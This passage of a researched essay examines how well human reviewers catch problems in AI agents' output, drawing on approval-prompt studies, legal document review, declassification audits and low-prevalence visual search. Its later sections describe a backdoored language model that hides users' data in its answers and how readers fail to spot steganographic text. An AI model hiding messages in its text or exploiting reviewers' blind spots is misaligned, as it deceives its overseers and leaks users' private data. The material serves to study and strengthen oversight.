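The game and Anthropic's experiment differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters most. Players volunteered, could play repeatedly, and were trying to score points in a short session. Time pressure probably made them worse at spotting threats, while the warning and the frequent threats probably made them better. Office reviewers are also under time pressure, but they don't see threats as often.

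### Prompts that explain more

People may miss dangerous requests partly because the prompts tell them so little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. Its 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file with an unremarkable name. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the file contains the raw invoice data, which the user had ruled out.

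Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
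| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would result in | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the facts around the result may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The study is exploratory because it had only 20 volunteers per prompt and no preregistered analysis plan. Even when people had everything they needed on one screen and half the requests were unsafe, they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

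The better prompts also made people refuse more harmless requests. If only 1 request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the most helpful prompt would stop many more leaks than the shortest one. But about 5% of refusals would be correct with either prompt, because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rose together.

The partner at the consulting firm, who sees only the finished report, has less to go on than most of these volunteers.

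Plain-language prompts may help too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in everyday words, including any data, recipient or sum of money involved. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

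Participants' approvals depended on the action. Only 7 of the 34 let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, and 12 let it read private messages, but 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Most of those 30 probably noticed the call and thought it useful. So an approval doesn't always mean the reviewer overlooked something, and this may also be true of some approvals in the other studies. The participants had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want to control, and they saw only 18 prompts, so they had little time to get tired.

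Letting people set rules beforehand didn't make them stricter. Another 35 participants could choose to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action, and they chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases. When asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% among participants who set no rules and reviewed every action. Those who set rules seem to have put off the decision without preparing to make it, though the groups are not strictly comparable because people with rules saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

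### When the secrets are the reviewer's own

Unlike these reviewers, the participants in another experiment were protecting their own secrets. For *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 450 people in the United States and gave each of them an agent that spoke for them in a group chat. The chat was either a weekly meeting with two colleagues or a discussion of a trip with two relatives, all played by software. Beforehand, the participants supplied real information about themselves, including three things they would not want the others in the chat to know, such as a medical appointment or a debt.

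The researchers varied how much the agent could access and how freely it could act. It could access everything the participant had supplied, everything except the private items, or nothing. It needed approval for every message, asked for approval only when a detector found something sensitive, or sent everything itself while the participant watched. Combining these settings produced nine groups of 50 people.

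In the three groups where the agent had access to the private items, it revealed at least one to the chat for every participant, or tried to in a message awaiting approval. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the agent's messages had contained any sensitive information. Of those the agent consulted only about suspicious messages, 68% said yes, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched. When the researchers excluded participants for whom the detector had made a mistake, the figures were 69.0%, 62.9% and 60.7%.

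Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking people only when there is a reason helps them notice leaks. That is plausible, given how people respond to a long run of prompts, but these figures are weak evidence for it because, with 50 people in a group, a gap of 10 percentage points could easily be chance. People who noticed a leak also had to act on it. Among the 50 people who approved every message, 30 noticed sensitive information and removed at least one item, compared with 28 of the 50 whom the agent consulted only about suspicious messages.

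More strikingly, many people in every group missed their own secrets. They had written the items down shortly before and knew who was in the chat, and the software displayed a reminder whenever its detector found something sensitive. Among people whose leaks were all caught by the detector, between 31% and 39%, depending on the group, still said there had been no sensitive information. Some of them may have seen the item and decided it wasn't that sensitive, since the survey asked only for a yes or no about the whole conversation.

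False alarms were rare. In the groups where the agent had no access to the private items, only 4% to 6% of people said that its messages contained sensitive information, and some of those people may have noticed something they had not thought to list. A hit rate of about 63% with so few false alarms is far better than any result in Anthropic's experiment. But unlike the partner reading a 40-page report, these reviewers knew every secret, had only five short messages to read and had help from software.

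People may also let a leak through because they like the message. In Zhang, Guo and Li's *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, 48.0% of participants preferred an agent's reply to the alternative or thought both equally good, even though the agent's reply leaked more. Participants' choices would have raised the leak rate from 15.7% to between 38.4% and 55.0%, depending on how one counts those who liked both replies equally.

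The detector in the group-chat study, the language model GPT-4o, did well by comparison. It first listed what might be sensitive in the participant's profile, then judged whether each message revealed any of it. Two researchers checked it by labelling all 2,250 of the agents' messages by hand. The detector caught 316 of the 377 messages that leaked sensitive information, a hit rate (or recall) of 0.838. It wrongly flagged 3 of the other 1,873, so its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.991.

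These scores don't show that the detector was better than the participants, because it classified each message while they gave one answer about a whole conversation. The detector also had the participant's profile and a description of the audience, which showed what could be leaked and to whom. About one message in six contained a leak, which is a high base rate. If one in 1,000 did, only about a third of the detector's flags would be correct at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

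Newer models struck a different balance between misses and false alarms. On the same messages, GPT-5.5 missed 7 leaks and wrongly flagged 106 messages, while Claude Opus 4.8 missed 19 and wrongly flagged 27. False alarms can reduce the safety gained from fewer misses, because each one is another prompt for someone to read, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them.

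## How reliable are people who review documents for a living?

Few of the people in these experiments reviewed anything for a living. Professional reviewers include lawyers who check which of a client's documents must go to the other side in a lawsuit, and government staff who check old records for secrets before their public release. They have training, instructions and good reason to be careful. Researchers and auditors have rechecked some of their work, which gives a rough idea of how much such reviewers miss.

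### Lawyers who thought they had found most of it

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. A court may punish a side that leaves some out, and a side that hands over too much may lose the right to keep its lawyers' advice confidential.

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, ran an early test of searching rather than reading. They studied the defence team in a large corporate lawsuit, which had just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) in a computer system that could search for any word. Two lawyers made 51 requests for information, and paralegals who knew the case ran the searches. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request and could ask for as many new searches as they liked. Searching for a request ended only when the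 lawyer confirmed in writing that the results were good enough.

Blair and Maron looked for what the searches had missed by sampling parts of the collection that were likely to contain other relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their searches had not returned them. Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. The true figure could be lower, because the samples did not cover the whole collection.

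The lawyers' mistake is understandable because about 79% of the documents they received were relevant, so the searches seemed to be working well, and they never saw the documents the searches had missed. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) cites a later experiment in which most people thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but the average was 7%.

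Someone who reads every page doesn't have to guess the right search words, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about content review. The overconfidence is more relevant. If the partner at the consulting firm finds and removes two confidential details from a report, she may feel that she has checked it well, but she can't tell from those two how many are left.

### Reading the same 5,000 documents again

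When the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI, the US Department of Justice asked for documents about the deal. Verizon had 225 lawyers work 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months to review 1.6 million items. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 per item.

About two years later, two teams, each with five experienced reviewers, read the same random sample of 5,000 of these documents without knowing what the lawyers had decided. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) reports that one team agreed with the lawyers on 76% of the documents and the other on 72%. The two teams agreed with each other on 70%.

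These agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because the original lawyers had judged only 488 of the 5,000 documents relevant. A reviewer who marked every document irrelevant would have agreed with them 90% of the time. One team marked 49% of those 488 documents relevant, and the other marked 54%.

The original lawyers also made mistakes, so these percentages are not true hit rates. Oot, a senior lawyer at Verizon who co-wrote the paper, settled the 1,487 cases where the two teams disagreed. Grossman and Cormack treated the resulting list as correct and calculated hit rates of 77% and 84%. This method overstates the teams' hit rates, because it counts any relevant document that both teams missed as irrelevant. The same two teams can therefore look mediocre or fairly good, depending on whose judgement is the standard.

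Other groups of reviewers disagreed about as much. Roitblat and colleagues describe a check in which reviewers in 2008 rechecked documents that others had judged in earlier years. The 2008 reviewers marked as relevant only 58% of the documents that the earlier reviewers had called relevant, and 18% of those that the earlier reviewers had rejected. Barnett and Godjevac compared several teams of legal reviewers and found low agreement, with no team clearly better than the rest.

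Some of this disagreement comes from the question reviewers are asked. A document's relevance to a merger is partly a matter of opinion, and a cautious lawyer will include more documents than a bold one. It is easier to judge whether a report reveals another client's fee, but whether a remark about a colleague's health is appropriate for a particular recipient may be as hard to settle as relevance.

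### Were the missed documents hard to judge?

Grossman and Cormack tried to separate disagreement from error. They used data from a 2009 exercise organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Lawyers wrote mock requests for documents, and a senior lawyer decided which documents were relevant to each request. Law students or professional reviewers read samples of about 7,000 documents per request, following written guidelines. Teams that disagreed with a reviewer's verdict could appeal to the senior lawyer.

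For five of the requests, Grossman and Cormack compared these readers with two teams that used software to choose what to read. One team had people judge some documents, trained a program on those judgments and read the documents that the program scored highest. The other team wrote many narrow search queries and kept testing and correcting them.

| Subject of the request | Readers | Readers' hit rate | Share of readers' flags that were correct | Hit rate with software |
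|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | Law students | 75.6% | 5.0% | 77.8% |
| Deals under a certain accounting rule | Law students | 79.9% | 26.7% | 67.3% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 25.2% | 12.5% | 86.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | Professionals | 36.9% | 25.5% | 76.2% |
| Football, including gambling on it | Professionals | 79.0% | 89.0% | 76.1% |

On average, the readers found 59.3% of the relevant documents and the software-assisted teams found 76.7%. With only five requests, that difference could be due to chance. The difference in false alarms was much clearer. On average, 84.7% of the documents the software-assisted teams selected were relevant, compared with 31.7% of those the readers selected. People on the software-assisted teams read only about 2% of the collection per request.

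The comparison favours software in one way, because Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams out of eleven that they thought most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack had worked on one of them. It also favours the human reviewers in some ways, because they had more detailed guidelines and their samples contained a larger share of relevant documents than the full collection. The software dates from 2009, so the hit rates for people will probably stay useful for longer than the comparison.

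The professionals did well on documents about football and badly on those about financial forecasts. Football is easy to recognise, while an email about whether a company will meet its targets can look like any other business email. Agents similarly protected card numbers better than personal preferences. But the law students found most of the documents about commodity deals, a technical subject, though they made about 19 wrong flags for every correct one.

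Grossman and Cormack then examined 211 documents that the professionals had rejected but that a software-assisted team and the senior lawyer considered relevant. The documents were about either football or destroying documents. They judged that 65% of the rejections were plain errors, 31% came from misreading the guidelines and only 4% were open to argument. In one of the plain errors, a professional reviewer decided that a short email had nothing to do with destroying documents, although its writer said they would be shredding until 11 a.m.

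The way documents were selected probably exaggerates the share of plain errors. A document entered the analysis only if both the software-assisted team and the senior lawyer thought it relevant, which would have removed many of the debatable ones. Still, trained reviewers with written guidelines had rejected 137 documents that were relevant on any reasonable reading. A reader can miss a leak written in plain words on page 31 in the same way.

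### Nuclear secrets on open shelves

Government reviewers look for something closer to a leak. In the 1990s, American agencies released many old records under an order from President Clinton. Some contained nuclear weapons information that should have stayed secret, such as details of bomb designs or the places where the United States had stored weapons. Congress required the Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear secrets, to report what the agencies had released by mistake.

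The US Department of Energy (1999) first reported on several sets of files with known releases. Its staff checked about 948,000 pages and found secret information in documents totaling about 14,890 pages. They also stopped the release of about 2,250 documents that other agencies had wrongly cleared. The department had strong evidence in only one case that someone had obtained and used the secret information. In that case, a researcher had used material on where the United States had deployed nuclear weapons in the early 1950s.

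Later reports counted the individual pages that contained secrets. The Department of Energy's *Third Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2001) lists 840 such pages among about 100 million. The department's twenty-fifth report under the same title (2007) lists more in a batch about one twenty-fifth the size. The table adds figures from the twelfth, twenty-first and twenty-second reports. Aftergood (2006) summarises the last of these in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*.

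| Report | Released pages checked again | Pages with secrets | Secret pages per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | About 100 million | 840 | 8 |
| Twelfth | About 1.28 million | 574 | 448 |
| Twenty-first | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3 |
| Twenty-second | Just over 465,000 | 736 | About 1,580 |
| Twenty-fifth | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 296 |

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, welcomed the twenty-first report. FAS's *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) calls the report's error rate "vanishingly small". The next batch had an error rate more than 400 times as high. The batches came from different collections, and army files from the 1950s may contain far more about nuclear weapons than unrelated microfilm, so the rates depend as much on the files as on the reviewers.

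We can't calculate from these rates what share of secret pages reviewers missed, because the reports count the secret pages they let through but not the ones they held back. Aftergood quotes the historian William Burr, who put the cost of checking 204 million pages at nearly $22 million, or about $3,300 for each secret page found. That implies roughly 6,700 secret pages, or 33 in a million. The first reviewers missed only about 3% of the secret pages if one page in 1,000 originally contained a secret, but about two-thirds if one in 20,000 did. Similarly, when a company reports very few leaks per million messages, its reviewers may be careful, or the messages may seldom contain anything private.

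The second reviewers must have missed some pages too, so agencies probably released more secrets than the audits found. The reports also don't describe how closely anyone read the files the first time, and agencies often decided on whole series of files at once. The audits therefore test the whole review system, including shortcuts such as these bulk decisions.

One of those shortcuts was to trust the classification markings on the documents. In the third report, 225 of the 288 documents with secrets were marked incorrectly, as were 307 of the 515 in the twenty-fifth. The department thinks this may have contributed to the mistakes. A reviewer who looks for a "Secret" stamp will miss a secret without one. But the remaining documents apparently had the right markings and still ended up on open shelves.

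### Why people miss what they seldom see

A reviewer's hit rate also depends on how often there is something to find. Psychologists have studied this mainly with pictures. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for target objects in artificial X-ray images of luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, even though the targets were no harder to see. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, which is worrying because the things they look for appear in well under 1% of images.

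Two different changes could explain the extra misses. People might become worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or they might want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, separates these with two numbers. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well someone can tell the two kinds of image apart. The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant they are to report a target. In the simplest version of the theory:

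- hit rate = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)
- false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0, a reviewer catches 84% of targets and wrongly flags 16% of harmless items. If the criterion rises to 1 and sensitivity stays the same, the reviewer catches 50% and wrongly flags about 2%.

People become much more reluctant to report targets when those targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found an average shift towards not reporting of 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). People's ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that journals may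 have favoured striking results, so the average could be too high.

This reluctance can be reasonable. If 1% of items contain a target, about 5% of the flags from the reviewer with the neutral criterion will be correct, compared with about 18% from the reluctant reviewer. An office that has to investigate every flag might prefer the reluctant reviewer, even though she misses half the targets.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably leads people to expect nothing. Office reviewers seldom get such feedback, so experiments that provide it may overstate how much their judgments shift.

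Attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, a reviewer might miss a leak without weighing the evidence for it at all.

### Planted items and second readers

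Making people slow down has mostly failed as a remedy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to make people wait before answering, to show them half the picture at a time and to tell them which parts they had not yet looked at. None eliminated the effect. Rewards have worked better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards than when all earned the same.

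Planting items for people to find is more promising. In a follow-up to the luggage experiment, Wolfe and colleagues inserted short bursts of images, half of which contained targets, into a long run in which only 2% did. People got feedback only during the bursts. They then missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, though they also raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this was the only one of the team's seven remedies that helped people find rare targets.

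Airport screening software sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Becker and colleagues tried a similar method with 50 students, who looked for a letter T among shapes like an L. When the researchers scattered 50 planted targets through the task, the students found more of the real ones, with hardly any extra false alarms. A single burst of 50 extra images, half of them with targets, helped another 52 students about as much.

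In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit depended on how often the planted items matched the real target. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked sooner at shapes that resembled the planted targets, not because they inspected more of the picture. If this also applies to documents, planting card numbers in reports would make the partner better at finding card numbers but do little to help her notice another client's fee. A firm would need to plant the kinds of leak it expects and make sure none of the planted ones went out.

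The other common safeguard is a second reader. In the Verizon sample, the two teams together picked out 72% of the documents that the original lawyers had called relevant, counting any document that either team chose. Separately, they picked out 49% and 54%. If their misses had been unrelated, the combined figure would have been 76%, so adding a second team helped nearly as much as could be expected. But together the teams also picked out 38% of the documents that the original lawyers had rejected, compared with 22% and 26% separately.

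Results with pictures are less consistent. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second reader reduced the rarity effect and another in which it didn't, because the two people tended to miss the same targets. Chen and Howe compared second readers with planted items, using artificial images, 4% of which contained a target. In one arrangement, two people looked at every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, planted targets raised the share of images with a target to 44%, one person looked at each image, and other people checked whatever that person flagged.

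Planted items made people more willing to report a target, which raised both hits and false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that planted items improved people's ability to tell targets from non-targets, and they advised against a hospital trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so a modest benefit could easily have been missed.

### Is reading like looking at pictures?

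It's reasonable to doubt that results about baggage screening apply to document review, because a screener looks for shapes, while a reviewer has to read sentences in order and work out what they mean.

Document reviewers, like radiologists, can stop looking too soon. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts medical screening with older research on vigilance, where people watched for signals that appeared briefly and vanished. A medical image stays in view until the radiologist decides to move on, and a page stays in view until the reviewer does.

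Some evidence also comes from text. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock had three groups sort harmless emails from malicious ones. Malicious emails made up 20% of the total for one group, 5% for another and 1% for the third. The review concludes that attackers have the advantage when attacks are rare. Grossman and Cormack likewise suspected that their readers would have missed more if they had read the whole Enron collection, where relevant documents were rarer than in the samples.

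Other research suggests that rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues discuss experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people sometimes widened it to include borderline cases. Deciding whether a remark is too private to send may be more like that task than like finding a weapon in a suitcase. A reviewer who sees very few real leaks could then start to flag trivial ones. Rarity probably affects content review, but the size of the effect is hard to predict, and the fourfold figure from the luggage experiment is not a reliable estimate for an office.

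### From lawyers' files to an agent's messages

The legal studies give the best available estimate for people who read text, with hit rates between about 25% and 84%. The readers had a written description of what to look for, and about one document in ten was relevant in the Verizon sample. The partner at the consulting firm has no such description, and leaks in her reports are probably much rarer, so she might do worse. But she reads one report at a time and knows her clients, while the lawyers had to review thousands of documents about someone else's business.

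An agent can easily produce more than one person can review carefully. Roitblat and colleagues report that the volunteers who judged documents in 2008 averaged about 21.5 an hour. At that speed, reviewing 1,000 messages of similar length a day would keep nearly six people busy full time. At Verizon's cost of about $8.50 per document, it would cost about $8,500 a day. People can review much faster when software has already sorted the documents. One team in Grossman and Cormack's study got through 20 a minute this way, but its members were confirming what the program had suggested, and three seconds per document was too little time to consider whose fee a number might be.

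The time available to correct a mistake also differs. The Department of Energy could remove records from the shelves years after their release, although three of the documents in its third report had already reached the internet. An email to a client is out of the sender's control within seconds, so reviewing it again a year later is too late to prevent any damage.

The biggest difference is that, as far as anyone knows, Enron's employees and the officials who wrote the old army files were not trying to get secrets past a future reviewer. Ordinary variety in wording still caused problems. In the lawsuit that Blair and Maron studied, about a train that failed to stop at the end of the line, one side wrote of "the unfortunate incident" and the other of an "accident" or a "disaster". An author who wants to avoid notice can choose such words on purpose, and can learn from each message that a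 reviewer stops.

Secure research data centres let approved researchers analyse confidential records, such as tax or hospital data, on a closed system, and staff check the results before they leave. A checker looks for numbers that could identify someone, such as a table cell that describes only two patients, or two tables whose difference reveals one person's data. This can catch an honest mistake, such as forgetting to combine small groups. But researchers also know the rules, so a dishonest one can submit a false table that satisfies them all, and the checker may not be able to tell it from a true one without repeating the analysis. The centres therefore also rely on choosing whom to admit and penalising those who break the rules.

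## Can readers tell text with a hidden message from ordinary text?

The things that the lawyers and archivists missed were at least visible to them. But if an agent hides another client's fee in its choice of words, the partner at the consulting firm can read every sentence of the report without seeing the fee. At most, she could notice that the writing seems odd.

To test whether people notice hidden messages, researchers mix ordinary text, called cover text, with similar-looking text that contains a hidden message, called carrier text. They then ask readers which texts they think contain a message. Two such tests, published about a year apart, had very different results.

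### Three readers who did well and three who did no better than guessing

In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) studied what could happen if someone altered a freely available language model to hide data from the user's documents in its answers. They altered two models, Ministral 8B and Llama 8B, and asked three employees of their own research group to tell the altered models' answers from the originals'. In one task, the readers saw two answers to the same request and tried to pick the one from the altered model. In the other, they judged answers one at a time, half of them from the altered model.

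The instructions listed possible signs of an altered model, such as unusual word choices, less natural prose or subtle patterns in the sentences. For the single answers, readers were also told that anywhere from 0% to 100% could come from altered models, so they couldn't improve their scores by aiming for half. By majority vote, they chose correctly in 86% of the pairs for one model and 91% for the other. They judged about 80% of the single answers correctly. With 100 pairs and 200 single answers, scores this high are very unlikely to be luck.

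Yet Meier and colleagues write in their abstract that the altered models "can evade human detection". They set two standards for evasion. Under the weaker one, readers can't recognise an altered model's answer on its own, and under the stronger one, they can't recognise it even beside a clean answer. Both models failed both. The researchers point out that their readers knew some answers came from altered models, which real users probably wouldn't know. That is a reasonable defence, and unwarned people do miss a lot, but the researchers didn't test any unwarned readers. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that the models could be better at escaping notice.

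Yan and Murawaki (2026) also used three readers in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*. For each of three language models, they mixed 250 texts that contained a hidden message with 250 that didn't, and asked the readers whether each text was machine-generated and contained hidden information. The readers were right about half the time.

| Test | Model | Task | Correct answers |
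|---|---|---|---|
| Meier and colleagues | Ministral 8B | Choose between two answers | 86% |
| Meier and colleagues | Llama 8B | Choose between two answers | 91% |
| Meier and colleagues | Ministral 8B | Judge one answer | 80% |
| Meier and colleagues | Llama 8B | Judge one answer | 79% |
| Yan and Murawaki | GPT-2 | Judge one text | 47.8% |
| Yan and Murawaki | OPT-1.3B | Judge one text | 46.6% |
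| Yan and Murawaki | Llama-2-7B | Judge one text | 50.6% |

Scores from guessing vary around 50%. The typical size of this variation, the standard error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) for *n* independent guesses. If each of Yan and Murawaki's scores rests on 500 independent judgements, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, and about 95% of people who guessed would score between 45.6% and 54.4%. All three scores are in that range, and the lowest is about one and a half standard errors below 50%.

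A reader with a little skill could also get such scores, so they don't prove that the readers were guessing. But taken together, they are consistent with very little skill at best. The average over all 1,500 texts is 48.3%, with a 95% interval that ends just below 51%. The readers flagged text with a hidden message about as often as ordinary text. They flagged between 41.2% and 52.4% of the carrier texts, depending on the model, and between 48.0% and 51.6% of the cover texts.

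### What gave the altered models away

Readers in Meier and colleagues' study said they had noticed occasional odd spellings and unusual capital letters. Language models seldom make such mistakes, so a misspelling is a better clue in an AI's report than in one written by a person. The altered models also gave shorter answers, which may have helped readers who saw two answers side by side. The original Llama model averaged 235 tokens per answer and the altered versions about 146, while Ministral's average fell from 176 to between 70 and 98.

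Yan and Murawaki designed their carrier texts to match the model's normal output statistically, so readers have no difference to notice. This is probably the main reason for the gap between the two tests.

However, the tests also differed in other ways. Yan and Murawaki used GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and two other small, old models. Such models write strange sentences even when no message is hidden, which gives readers many false clues. The texts may also have been very short, since those in the paper's main experiment with GPT-2 averaged about 22 tokens, or roughly one sentence. The question also combined two issues, whether a machine wrote the text and whether it held a message. All the texts were machine-written, but a reader who thought a person had written one would have answered no without considering whether it held a message.

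These conditions would make any flaws harder to spot, so Yan and Murawaki's test can't show how well people would do with clumsier carrier texts. Meier and colleagues' scores depend on the flaws in the two models tested. Their readers recognised side effects of the hiding and didn't have to find the hidden data. An attacker who removed the odd spellings would remove the clue readers relied on, so 80% isn't a general detection rate for hidden messages.

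### What 80% accuracy would mean for one reviewer

The readers' higher scores on pairs don't mean that they were more perceptive when they could compare. Choosing between two answers is simply easier, because one of them must be from the altered model. Signal detection theory predicts how much easier. A reader with sensitivity *d′* and no leaning towards either verdict should be right this often:

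- single answers: Φ(*d′*/2)
- pairs: Φ(*d′*/√2)

A score of 80% on single answers implies a *d′* of about 1.7, which predicts 88% on pairs. A score of 79% on single answers predicts 87%. The actual scores on pairs were 86% and 91%, and the differences from the predictions could be due to chance. The scores on single answers are the better guide to content review, because the partner doesn't get a clean copy of the same report to compare.

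The partner also works alone, while Meier and colleagues report the majority vote of three readers. If each reader is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so a majority score of 80% would require each reader to be right only about 71% of the time. The readers probably shared some mistakes, since they were looking for the same signs in the same answers, so a typical reader probably scored between 71% and 80%.

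Even 80% accuracy would produce mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of carrier texts and wrongly flags 20% of cover texts. If one report in 100 holds a hidden message, only about 4% of her flags will be correct. She would have to investigate about 25 flagged reports to find one real leak, and it isn't obvious how she would do that, because she can't tell from an odd spelling what data the report might hold.

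She would do much better if she judged the model instead of each report. An altered model like those in *TrojanStego* hides data routinely, so each report adds evidence. Suppose she reads 10 reports from one model and flags the model if at least 6 look suspicious. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, she would catch an altered model about 97% of the time and wrongly flag a clean one less than 1% of the time. This assumes that her mistakes are independent, and it wouldn't work for a model that rarely hides data. It also wouldn't help readers like Yan and Murawaki's, because someone who flags half of all reports will flag about as many from a clean model as from an altered one.

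### Tests that ask about quality

Many other tests with human readers measure how well text with a hidden message is written. In *TI-StegoAlign* (2026), ten people rated texts for fluency, coherence and faithfulness to a reference text, without knowing which method had produced each one. A high rating shows that a text reads well, but not that a suspicious reader could not tell it from ordinary text.

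Some larger quality tests involve watermarks, which are hidden signals that a developer adds to a model's text so that software can later recognise it as AI-generated. A watermark serves a different purpose from a hidden stolen secret, but readers face a similar problem in detecting either one.

*TextSeal* (2026) tested 6,000 pairs of generated answers to everyday questions in five languages, with a watermark in one answer from each pair. Three annotators compared each pair without knowing which answer had the watermark. They had postgraduate education, native fluency and at least two years' experience. The result was a tie for 79% of pairs, including pairs where all three annotators voted differently. In the rest, they preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the other answer 620 times.

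So the watermark did little or no harm to the answers' quality. If it had caused misspellings like those in *TrojanStego*, the annotators would probably have preferred the answers without it. But nobody asked them to find the watermark, and a reader who likes two answers equally may still be able to tell which one is unusual.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind watermark that preserves the quality of the text and that purpose-built software detects with high accuracy. Text can therefore hold a signal that is easy to find with the right tool but doesn't noticeably affect how well the text reads. Unlike a watermark's developer, a company checking for an attacker's message usually doesn't have that tool.

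*PostMark* (2024) comes closer to a detection test. Its watermark adds words to the text. The researchers gave annotators 20 answers with the watermark and 20 without, and asked them to highlight any words that seemed out of place and might have been added afterwards. The annotators found only 3% of the added words, and fewer than half of the words they highlighted had been added. They highlighted more words in the watermarked answers, an average of 3.45 compared with 2.2 in the others. They may have vaguely sensed that something was wrong without knowing what, but with 20 answers of each kind, the difference could be chance.

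Older studies used other questions. *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (2020) showed crowd workers the start of a news article and asked whether the next sentence was a proper continuation. The workers rejected sentences with hidden messages mostly because of factual errors, which language models of the time also made in ordinary text. *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (2021) had crowd workers rate texts with hidden messages and real texts on a five-point scale.

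*On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems* (2022) criticises the field for lacking a standard definition of what it means for a hidden message to escape a reader's notice. Some researchers asked whether a human had written the text, while others asked whether it suited its context. The more recent survey by Yan and colleagues examined 95 papers on generating carrier text and found that most included no test with human readers.

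Yan and colleagues also warn that people may not accept a text as normal even if it is a statistical match. The text matches the model's own output, which may look strange in its setting. For example, a social media post in a language model's style could stand out among posts by people. Carrier texts in published experiments also often break off abruptly, which any reader could see. An out-of-place style is less of a problem for an agent that already writes a company's reports, because readers expect those reports to sound like a language model.

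### People who can recognise AI writing

Studies of a related skill, telling AI writing from human writing, have tested far more people, and most did badly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to recognise AI-written self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In other research, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

Professional knowledge of the subject doesn't reliably help. In *Confidence without consensus?*, urologists judged whether a person or an AI had written summaries of urology research, and were right 49.3% of the time. In a study reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones.

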